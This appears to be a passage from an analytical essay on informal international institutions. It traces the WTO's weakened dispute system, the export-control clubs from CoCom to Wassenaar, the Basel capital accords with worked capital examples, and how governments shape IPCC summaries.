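The system still resolves some disputes. Some governments accept panel reports without appealing, and others settle. The Jakarta Post reports 55 new cases from the start of the paralysis to October 2026, or about eight a year, compared with about 35 a year in the WTO's first decade. The paralysis may not be the only reason for the fall.

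The other half of the original bargain has also weakened. On 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on extra American duties. The duties followed two Section 301 investigations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

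### Features gained and lost

| Feature | GATT in 1986 | WTO in 1995 | WTO at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | Binding but provisional, with optional codes | A full treaty, with nearly every agreement binding on all members | Unchanged |
| Precise rules | Detailed on tariffs, uneven elsewhere | Much wider coverage, with some vague compromises | Still hard to revise, because of consensus |
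| Delegated decisions | Panels whose reports the loser could block | Panels and an Appellate Body, with automatic adoption | Panels, with working appeals only inside the interim arrangement |
| Staff and budget | A secretariat without a formal organisation | The secretariat of a treaty organisation | Still in place |
| Review of compliance | Mostly the loser's own report | Closer monitoring of rulings, and regular published reviews of members' trade policies | Still in place, but weaker where an appeal blocks the ruling |
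| Consequences | Penalties only if the defendant did not object | Automatic permission for penalties | Avoidable by appealing into the void |

The WTO has weakened mainly in delegated decisions and consequences, where it had gone furthest beyond GATT. The United States could cause this without renegotiating the treaty or leaving the organisation. The WTO's court needs new judges every few years and any member can block their appointment, whereas the treaty's obligations remain in force unless governments act to change them.

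## 1949–2026: Export-control clubs that stayed informal

While GATT's members were making trade easier, many of them were also agreeing on which exports to restrict. An export control is a national law that requires a company to get a licence before it sells certain goods abroad, mostly weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. One country's controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, so supplier countries have coordinated their controls in small clubs since 1949. Four clubs exist today, and none can order a member to grant or refuse a licence.

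### CoCom and the four clubs

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It began work in January 1950. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) calls it an informal forum associated with NATO. According to the report, CoCom covered civilian goods too because NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on superior technology, and it could lose that advantage if its companies sold the technology to the other side. According to the political scientist Mastanduno, CoCom came to include every NATO country except Iceland, as well as Japan and, from 1989, Australia.

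CoCom, the first of these clubs, agreed on lists of goods and also had a power over individual sales that the present clubs lack. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country asked the other members for an exception, and any of them could object. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study for the US Congress, has tables of the exceptions CoCom approved, with a separate count for computers.

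CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. They kept their controls in force while they negotiated a successor. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates their agreement to December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in July 1996. Russia, CoCom's main target, joined as a full member.

By then three specialised clubs existed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) (NSG) traces its origin to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. In 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Under its strictest rule,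 members should almost never export rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

| Club | Formed | Goods | Russia a member? | China a member? | Who does the office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear and related dual-use items | Yes | Yes | Japan's mission in Vienna |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological items | No | No, application stalled | Australia |
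| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Yes | No, application stalled | France |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and other dual-use items | Yes | No, application stalled | A small secretariat in Vienna |

### One licence application

In each club, members agree on a detailed list of goods. The list does not bind governments, but each member writes it into its own licensing law, which binds its companies. A member that refuses a licence notifies the others. Under what officials call the no-undercut rule, another member should not approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the one that refused. Under Wassenaar's looser version, a member can approve the sale and report it afterwards.

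Suppose a German company receives an order for a filament-winding machine, which winds carbon fibre into strong, light tubes. Factories use such machines to make gas cylinders, but a weapons programme could use one to make rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The machine is on the NSG's dual-use list and therefore on the EU's list, which is binding law in Germany. The company applies to the German export office for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials find that the buyer shares an address with a firm that buys for a secret enrichment plant, and they refuse the licence.

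Germany then notifies the other members. When the buyer approaches a Japanese manufacturer, Japanese officials see the notice and must consult Germany before they decide. They could still approve the sale, because the NSG takes no collective decisions on licences, and Germany would have no panel to appeal to. If the buyer finds a manufacturer outside the group, that country's government is not bound by the no-undercut rule. The buyer could also order a slightly less capable machine that falls outside the list. Germany could still stop that sale under a "catch-all" rule, which the NSG adopted in 2004 for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

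### The nuclear group's stricter rules of 1992

The NSG's first guidelines, published in 1978, contained a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment and materials that members would export only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect their use. The United States had wanted more, but the suppliers could not agree to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, to control dual-use goods or to exchange information about suspicious programmes. The group then stopped meeting until 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place.

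The revival of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had two causes. In 1990 a committee at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) called for closer coordination of export controls and for inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme. According to the group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, Iraq had put much of that effort into buying dual-use items outside the group's controls and using them to build items on the trigger list.

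The revival began before the discoveries in Iraq, which probably sped it up. Members met in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991 and set up a working group on dual-use exports before the inspections began. A British file summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023) describes the meeting as a success despite early worries about its informality.

In Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted the dual-use guidelines, the system of refusal notices and the duty to consult. Hansard (1992), the British parliamentary record, reports 27 participating countries, and VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the new list at about 65 items. The members also made full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections of all of a country's nuclear activities, a condition for new nuclear exports to any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. Before that, a government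 could buy a reactor under inspection while running an uninspected plant elsewhere.

The NSG kept adding rules. In 2005 it agreed on a procedure for suspending exports to countries that broke their inspection agreements, and in 2013 it completed a three-year review that made 54 amendments to its lists. By 2026 it had 48 members, much more precise rules, and a regular way for members to learn which exports the others had refused.

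The group's other institutional features hardly developed. The guidelines are still not legally binding, and no third party has the authority to interpret them. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget, so Japan keeps the records, the United States runs the information system and Germany hosts the website. Members exchange experience about licensing, but they do not publish reviews of one another's decisions. A member that ignores the guidelines risks complaints and lost trust, but there is no agreed penalty.

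### Why the suppliers did without a treaty

A treaty would have added little control over companies, because national licensing laws already bound them. In the EU, companies in 27 countries must obey rules that began as informal agreements. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six updates between 2021 and 2025 that kept the EU's binding list in line with the clubs' decisions and, in the latest update, with further commitments by member states.

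The small number of suppliers also helped. Seven governments could settle the first nuclear guidelines in private, and all of them wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An informal group could include suppliers outside the NPT. A separate body, the Zangger Committee, had met since 1971 to interpret the treaty's export clause, but France, a major nuclear exporter, had not joined the treaty and could take part in the London meetings without doing so.

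Security affairs usually require secrecy, which also made a treaty with a court less attractive, because the court would have needed evidence that governments often want to hide. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defends its closed meetings as necessary for frank discussion and consensus.

Importing countries have complained that the NSG imposes conditions they had no part in writing and keeps useful technology from them. A treaty open to every state would have given them a say over the control lists, which is probably one reason suppliers found a treaty less attractive. The group replies that it has refused exports to few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. But this is the suppliers' own account, and a government that could not see the evidence behind a refusal has little reason to be satisfied with it.

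### The exception for India

India was the hardest test of the NSG's 1992 supply condition. The country had never joined the NPT, had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation, which the NSG's rules did not allow.

After three years of discussion, the NSG's members agreed by consensus in September 2008 to permit exports to India's civilian facilities that were under IAEA inspection. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members must report the transfers they approve.

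The exception brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, but it also allowed nuclear trade with the country whose test had led suppliers to form the group. A powerful sponsor could obtain the exception in 2008 without any parliament having to amend a treaty. The same flexibility had let members tighten the rule in 1992. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has refused membership bids from both India and Pakistan because neither is a party to the NPT. India was still seeking support for its membership in 2026.

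### Resolution 1540

The clearest increase in states' legal obligations came from the United Nations. In early 2004 investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, using workshops and traders in countries outside the NSG. That April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to establish and enforce controls, including export controls, against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

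The resolution requires "appropriate" controls but leaves each state to choose them, so it did not turn the clubs' lists into international law. It also does not deal with conventional arms, Wassenaar's main subject. But a government writing an export law needs a list of what to control, and the clubs publish theirs. SIPRI's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025) describes that group's guidelines and lists as de facto international standards, and many countries outside the clubs use such lists as their main reference. States could use the lists to help meet their duty to the Security Council, so members never had to give the clubs themselves legal authority.

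### Did the controls work?

Licensing figures show that governments apply the rules. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) counts €77.6 billion of authorised dual-use exports from the EU in 2024, about 3 per cent of the goods the EU sold abroad, and 487 refused transactions. These figures are weak evidence of the effect on weapons programmes, because they leave out sales that companies never attempted for fear of refusal and do not show whether the refused buyers found another supplier.

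The history of individual programmes gives mixed evidence:

- **Iraq's nuclear programme** got around the controls for years. But Iraq had to build equipment that it could not openly buy, which suggests that the trigger list cost it time.
- **The Condor II missile**, a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, ended in the early 1990s, and Argentina then joined the MTCR. Supplier controls made parts harder to get, but the United States was also pressing Argentina, and the project had money trouble.
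- **Pakistan** tested nuclear weapons in 1998 after years of buying centrifuge parts from European companies.
- **North Korea** tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and built long-range missiles, although all four clubs tried to keep the technology from it.

The controls could probably delay a programme that needed foreign parts, especially if its government also faced diplomatic pressure. They did not stop determined governments that accepted the consequences and found other suppliers. It is harder to estimate how much delay the clubs caused, because nobody can observe the same programme without them.

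### Russia's veto and the controls outside Wassenaar

All four clubs decide by consensus. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its vote to block additions to the lists of the three clubs it belongs to, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Wassenaar has no way to expel Russia. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia would not vote for its own removal and values its seat for the status and the veto. Montenegro's government complains that Russia has also been blocking the country's entry (The Geopost, *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, 2025).

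Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. On 6 September 2024 the United States began to require licences for exports of certain quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other advanced items to every country. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* explains that the rule exempts exports to countries with comparable controls. American companies can therefore sell more easily to a country that adopts similar controls. The United States could create this reward alone, and it is stronger than anything Wassenaar offers for compliance.

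In *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an early step towards a new regime. It counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia.

Several EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had adopted national lists that did not fully match. EU law lets the Commission add items to the common list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the clubs or in treaties. On 23 May 2025 all 27 governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar had not agreed to the items. The Commission then added the items to the EU list.

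The EU extended these controls on 20 November 2026. The 2025 entries covered chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The new entries, set out in National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), also cover data-centre chips rated from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Further entries cover equipment used with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns on chips.

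These rules are precise and legally binding at home, but the countries that share them have no treaty, secretariat or joint procedure for settling disputes. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which reports on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, calls the quantum controls largely harmonised but legally separate. Any of the governments could change its rules without the others' consent. The controls may also encourage the countries they target to make the goods themselves. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that they are speeding up the development of China's quantum supply chain.

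### The clubs in 2026

Wassenaar still functions, within limits. Its 42 members updated the entries on lasers and cameras in December 2025 and removed underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). In the EU's November 2026 list, many of the changes that came from the clubs relaxed older limits, such as those on industrial lasers, while the new chip controls came from outside them. However, the Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, agreed on a stricter rule for machines that make DNA and RNA, controlling those that can build chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500.

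Proposals to replace the clubs have won little support. SIPRI notes that governments discussed quantum computers and semiconductors at Wassenaar before adopting their own controls. Members therefore still use the club's technical work, even when Russia blocks agreement.

The clubs have problems besides Russia. They depend on suppliers having a common interest in what they refuse to sell, but the United States and China increasingly use export controls against each other. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, and the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. China has imposed its own controls on critical minerals, which go far beyond the clubs' lists.

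## 1974–2008: Basel bank-capital rules spread without a treaty

The export-control clubs wrote detailed lists, which their members made binding through national law. Bank supervisors used the same method, but their main rule, a minimum level of capital for banks, spread far beyond the countries that wrote it.

In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had paid it Deutsche marks that day and were waiting for the dollars it owed them in New York. The closure came at 4.30 p.m. in Germany, 10.30 a.m. in New York, and the dollars never arrived. Franklin National Bank in the United States failed the same year.

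International banking had grown faster than its supervision. According to *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, American banks had 131 foreign branches in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980. A bank could open offices where supervision was weak, and supervisors at home might then relax their own rules to keep its business. Regulators called this a "competition in laxity". At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of large industrial economies, set up the Basel Committee to deal with such problems.

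### A committee without powers

The Committee brought together officials from twelve countries three or four times a year. It had no staff of its own, so the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks, supplied a secretariat. The Committee had no founding treaty, made decisions by consensus, and could not legally bind its members.

Blunden (1977), the Basel Committee's first chairman, wrote in *International co-operation in banking supervision* that governments would guard bank supervision too jealously to put it under an international authority. He added that the Committee deliberately did not try to harmonise national systems. In 1988, however, it published a common capital rule.

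At first, members mainly exchanged information. The governors had asked for early warnings of trouble, but the Committee soon decided that an international reporting system would duplicate national ones and break some countries' secrecy laws. Instead, it relied on supervisors who knew one another well enough to pass on unconfirmed reports. When a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud failed in 1976, supervisors in four countries handled the collapse together and, by Blunden's account, there was hardly any market reaction.

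Such exchanges required privacy, which worried legislators. The GAO team could not see the Committee's minutes or internal studies, and the organisers of a 1984 supervisors' conference refused its request to attend.

### The Concordat

The Basel Committee's first agreement was the *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat. It set out guidelines for dividing the supervision of a bank's offices abroad between the parent bank's home supervisor and the supervisor in the host country.

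A foreign branch is legally part of its parent bank, so the home supervisor had the main responsibility for the branch's solvency (whether its assets exceed its debts). The host supervisor looked first at the branch's liquidity (whether it could make payments as they fell due). A subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's law, so the host supervisor had the main responsibility for both its solvency and its liquidity.

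This division left gaps. In July 1982 the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano failed. It had borrowed through a Luxembourg holding company that the authorities there did not supervise as a bank. In 1983 the Committee replaced the Concordat with its *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments*. Under the new text, the home supervisor was jointly responsible for a subsidiary's solvency and was expected to judge the bank's worldwide business as a whole, an approach called consolidated supervision. The text also covered holding companies.

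The 1983 text still contained only "recommended guidelines". But if a host country considered a foreign bank's home supervision inadequate, the text advised it to discourage the bank from operating there, or to forbid this if the law allowed. A country with weak supervision now risked having its banks shut out of other markets.

### From the debt crisis to the 1988 Accord

In 1982 Mexico and then other Latin American countries could no longer pay their debts to foreign banks. Many large banks had little capital, which is money from owners and similar sources that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* describes the Committee's growing concern that the main international banks were weakening just as the risks increased.

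No country wanted to raise its bank-capital requirements alone. Capital costs banks more than borrowing, so higher requirements would put its banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. In 1983 the US Congress directed the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to press other countries to maintain or improve their banks' capital.

The Committee began talks on common capital standards in 1984. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach 2018), a study based on central bank archives, finds that the governors put considerable pressure on the talks. Even so, the GAO reported in early 1986 that members still disagreed about what counted as capital, how to measure it and how much was enough.

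In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom went ahead without the others and published a joint proposal for measuring a bank's capital against its risks. GAO's *Implementation of Risk-Based Capital Adequacy Standards* (1991) describes this proposal as the foundation for the Committee's own. The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final agreement, usually called the 1988 Accord or Basel I, in July 1988.

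The other members got concessions on what counted as capital. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) divided capital into two tiers. Tier 1, the core, consisted of shareholders' money and published reserves. Tier 2 listed weaker forms from which each national supervisor could choose, including financial instruments specific to Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Banks could also count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on shares they owned, which mattered most to Japanese banks. One member rejected this broad definition and said it would keep pressing for a definition limited to core capital.

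### How the 8 per cent rule works

The Accord required an internationally active bank to have capital worth at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of that had to be tier 1. To find the risk-weighted total, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects how risky the Committee judged that type of asset to be, and adds up the results. Suppose a bank has $100 million in each of four types:

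| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | $100m | 100% | $100m | $8.0m |
| Home mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m | $4.0m |
| Claims on banks in the OECD area | $100m | 20% | $20m | $1.6m |
| Bonds of OECD-area governments | $100m | 0% | $0m | $0.0m |
| Total | $400m | | $170m | $13.6m |

The OECD area here means roughly the rich industrial countries. The bank needs $13.6 million of capital, at least $6.8 million of it tier 1. Owners and similar investors, rather than depositors and other ordinary lenders, must have supplied at least $13.6 million of the $400 million, though the bank does not set this money aside.

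The minimum is only 3.4 per cent of the bank's total assets. If the bank sold its company loans and bought government bonds with the proceeds, the minimum would fall by $8 million even though the bank would be no smaller.

Simple weights made banks easy to compare but created odd incentives. A bank had to hold as much capital against a loan to a strong company as against a loan to a weak one. Because Thailand was outside the OECD, a $100 million loan to a Thai bank required $8 million of capital if it ran for more than a year but only $1.6 million if it was due within a year. The economist Dani Rodrik argues that Basel I thus encouraged risky short-term borrowing and may have helped cause the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

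### Why ignoring the rule became costly

In the Committee's member countries, much of the Accord's force came from national law. American regulators wrote the standard into enforceable rules for all banks, and the European Community adopted very similar requirements as binding law. Japan's finance ministry applied it by official notice, but only to banks with business abroad. GAO found that members saw the Accord as binding although nobody could enforce it as a treaty.

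The Committee sent the Accord to supervisors around the world and encouraged them to adopt it for banks with significant international business. Countries outside the Committee had no vote on its content, but they had several reasons to follow it.

Access to foreign markets was one reason the rules spread. In 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a fraudulent bank whose structure had let it avoid effective supervision by any one of them. The United States then passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which generally let a foreign bank open an office only if its home authorities supervised its business as a whole. In 1992 the Basel Committee turned the Concordat's main principles into *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups and their cross-border establishments*. These conditions concerned supervision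 in general rather than the 8 per cent ratio, but a government that ignored the best-known capital rule would have found it harder to show that its supervision was adequate.

Market pressure gave banks a direct reason to meet the capital ratio. A common standard let investors and other banks compare a bank in Seoul with one in Frankfurt, and GAO reported that market participants were demanding more information about capital. A bank below 8 per cent risked paying more to borrow or being refused business by other banks.

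The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank added pressure later. In 1997 the Committee published 25 principles for bank supervision, drafted with help from supervisors outside the G10. They included the 1988 capital minimum for internationally active banks. From 1999 the IMF and the World Bank used the principles in joint assessments of countries' financial systems. Mengie and Arcuri (2019), in *The Global Financial Regulatory System and the Rule of Law*, attribute worldwide compliance with Basel standards to such partnerships, because formal organisations can offer governments incentives that the Committee cannot. That may be true of poorer countries that needed loans or advice, but it cannot explain the early spread of the Accord, which was more than ten years old when the assessments began.

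Together these pressures made the 8 per cent minimum binding in practice on banks that did business abroad. They had less effect on banks that operated only at home. Those banks needed no foreign licence and little foreign money, so their governments could adopt the rule late, loosely or not at all.

### Adoption on paper and in practice

By January 1991 all twelve members were implementing the Accord. In the six members that GAO examined, most of the banks covered already met the final standard or were close to it. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that G10 banks with substantial international business met the minimum. According to the BIS history, "virtually all countries with active international banks" eventually introduced the Accord.

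That last phrase describes adoption by governments but doesn't give the number of countries. According to the same history, supervisors from 140 countries endorsed a 1996 report, but that report concerned cooperation over cross-border banks, not the capital rule. Neither statement shows how strictly supervisors applied the ratio. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), a book chapter, argues that Basel standards suited the advanced economies that wrote them. Developing countries often found that full adoption cost more than it was worth, and were likely to apply the rules half-heartedly.

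Members could also report good ratios without having strong banks. If a bank expects to lose $30 million on a bad loan but does not write the loan down, its reported capital is $30 million too high. The Accord warned that this could make ratios misleading, but it largely left national authorities to decide how banks should treat expected losses.

Japanese banks had a different difficulty, because their capital depended partly on share prices. A bank holding shares bought for $1 billion and now worth $5 billion could count $1.8 billion of the gain as capital. If the price halved, it could count only $675 million. Under the 8 per cent capital requirement, the difference could support about $14 billion of company loans. When Japanese share prices fell in 1990, the banks lost some of this capital and had to reduce their assets.

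Nobody systematically checked whether members' national rules matched what they had agreed. The Committee monitored and discussed the Accord, but it did not begin formal reviews of its members until 2012.

### Experts, American pressure or dominant markets?

Political scientists disagree about why the Accord succeeded. Ethan Kapstein stresses that supervisors shared a problem, since each wanted safer banks but feared handicapping its own, and that years of joint work gave them a common understanding of the solution. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that the Accord served American politicians. Congress was angry at the banks after the debt crisis and wanted tighter rules, but the banks objected that they would lose business. A common standard let politicians satisfy both by imposing costs on foreign competitors, above all the Japanese. Beth Simmons emphasises the size of the American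 and British financial markets. Once those two countries had chosen a rule, banks elsewhere had to meet it to keep their reputation and their access to business.

Kapstein's explanation fits the Concordat best. Every supervisor gained if no bank escaped supervision, and there was little money to fight over. Experts also mattered in 1988. The method for measuring risks that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet, for instance, came from a Committee report of March 1986. Drach points out that the governors could not have written the reports themselves, because only the supervisors could devise such rules. But the same experts had failed to agree for two years, and shared knowledge does not explain why they succeeded so soon after January 1987.

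The timing supports Oatley and Nabors. Congress had asked for foreign action in 1983, and the talks moved quickly once the United States and Britain had a rule they could apply on their own. Fairer competition is also one of the Accord's two stated aims. However, if the main purpose was to burden Japanese banks, the allowance for unrealised share gains was a large concession to them. American banks had to raise capital or sell assets too. The United States probably did want to shift costs, but it accepted a weaker standard to get other governments to agree.

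Neither argument explains much about countries outside the Committee, which did not take part in the bargain. Simmons explains their behaviour better. Her argument also fits Japan's decision to apply the Accord only to banks with foreign business, since the American and British markets could punish only those banks. It fits the United States less well, because American regulators applied the Accord to small local banks too.

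Different steps therefore seem to have had different causes. The experts made the early cooperation possible and worked out the method, American and British pressure ended the deadlock, and the importance of those two markets helped spread the resulting rules.

None of this produced a treaty. According to the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, whose work the 2023 chapter summarises, the major financial powers, their banks and their regulators all benefited from rules that were common enough to limit competition through lax regulation but loose enough for each country to adjust. The Committee could also revise its rules easily, and it amended the Accord in 1991, 1995 and 1996.

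### Basel II and the crisis of 2008

The 1996 amendment required banks to hold capital against losses from changes in market prices, and for the first time let them use their own statistical models to calculate part of their required capital. Basel II, published in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended this idea to loans. It also added rules on how supervisors should review a bank's capital and on what banks must disclose.

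Under Basel II, a large bank could estimate how likely its borrowers were to default, and the estimate helped to set the risk weight on their loans. This corrected a fault in Basel I, which treated strong and weak companies alike, but it also let banks hold less capital if their estimates were optimistic. If a bank's model cut the average weight on $1 billion of company loans from 100 to 50 per cent, its minimum capital fell from $80 million to $40 million. Banks without approved models could use the standard method, which relied on credit rating agencies and gave the safest-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20 per cent. A bank could therefore own $1 billion of them with $16 million of capital, less than it would lose if their value fell by 2 per cent.

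The 2023 chapter attributes the weak requirements to regulators' limited understanding of new financial products, the influence of large banks, and governments that wanted to protect their banking industries. Rodrik adds that the standards treated each bank separately, although the danger from one bank's actions depends on whether the rest of the system can still raise cash.

Basel II cannot fully explain the crisis, because American commercial banks were still under the 1988 rules when it began in 2007, apart from the models they used for trading. The 1988 rules also had gaps. They set no minimum for cash or other assets that a bank could sell quickly. They required no capital for a promise to lend that lasted a year or less, while a longer promise to lend a company $100 million required $4 million. Banks used short promises to support separate funds that held mortgage securities, and often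 held little or no capital against those promises. When investors stopped lending to the funds in 2007, the banks had to provide the money or take back the securities.

A bank could meet the 8 per cent minimum in full and still have very little capital for its size, and not enough cash to survive if other banks stopped lending to it. Better enforcement of the same rules would not have changed that. Many commentators instead blame poor enforcement, and national supervisors did apply the standards unevenly. Stricter supervisors might have caught some weak banks earlier.

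## 1988–2026: The IPCC gains authority

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research on climate change for its 195 member governments. It does no research of its own and, unlike the Basel Committee, does not set regulatory standards for its members. It also began without a treaty, when two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set it up in 1988.

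### A compromise in Washington

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and concluded that global temperature would rise more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. They attended as individuals, so their conclusion did not bind any government. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just helped governments reach a convention on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate too. He wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action.

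*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how American agencies argued over their reply. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first. All of them could accept an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The mechanism gave the White House more time, and it made a later treaty more likely because other governments would take part in the assessment.

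The United States was the largest funder of the UN system, and its proposal shaped the resolution that WMO's Executive Council passed in June 1987. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling the climate issue as he had controlled the ozone talks, so they proposed that WMO and UNEP run the new body together.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* gives a similar motive but a later date. In its account, the Reagan administration preferred a panel of government representatives because it feared that independent scientists would make more strong statements like those at a June 1988 conference in Toronto. The motive is plausible, but WMO had made its decision a year before the conference.

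An independent panel already existed when the IPCC was founded in 1988. Two years earlier, WMO, UNEP and a federation of scientific unions had appointed six respected experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. The group had no budget and no duty to report to governments, which knew little about its work. It last met in 1990. Both bodies drew on much the same science, so good experts were clearly not enough to make governments listen.

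### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation, which means ways to limit emissions. Each group prepares its main report as follows:

1. Governments approve an outline with chapter titles and a list of topics.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the scientists who lead the working group choose the authors.
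3. The authors, who are unpaid, write a draft for other experts to review.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft.
5. Governments comment on the final draft of a short summary for policymakers.
6. Delegates meet for about a week and approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room. They then accept the full report without debating its wording.

According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance means that governments consider the full report comprehensive, objective and balanced. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that one assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

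Governments can influence a report before writing begins. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that some have opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

### How approval binds and dilutes

In an approval session, delegates discuss one sentence or figure at a time. If a few object, they may meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall. If many object, the chair can send the matter to a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If the delegates cannot reach a compromise, the panel can record the disagreement or delete the passage.

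Governments cannot easily change a sentence without the authors' consent, because the panel would face severe criticism if they did. De Pryck retells a story from the philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding in treaty talks, because its own delegate has already accepted it. The UN's biodiversity panel has copied the procedure, but governments gave the UN's new scientific panel on AI more independence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

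The same procedure lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut a graph of emissions by countries' income group from the mitigation summary, along with a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers.

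Other passages have been approved despite strong opposition. *Changing climate change* traces the history of the "carbon budget", the idea that total carbon dioxide emissions over time largely determine how much the world warms. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on it in 2013, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The chapter's authors had expected the resistance and prepared the underlying text carefully.

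Two studies go beyond single cases. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries*, by Mach and colleagues, found that recent summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval. Governments therefore usually add material rather than cut it, though length is little guide to whether the added words clarify a finding or weaken it. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, by Bayer and Crippa (2025), examines governments' written comments on a draft summary and argues that national interests explain who tries to shape the text. Bayer and Crippa's earlier work found more intervention from states whose economies depend heavily on carbon. This is good evidence of motive, but a government that comments often does not necessarily get the changes it wants.

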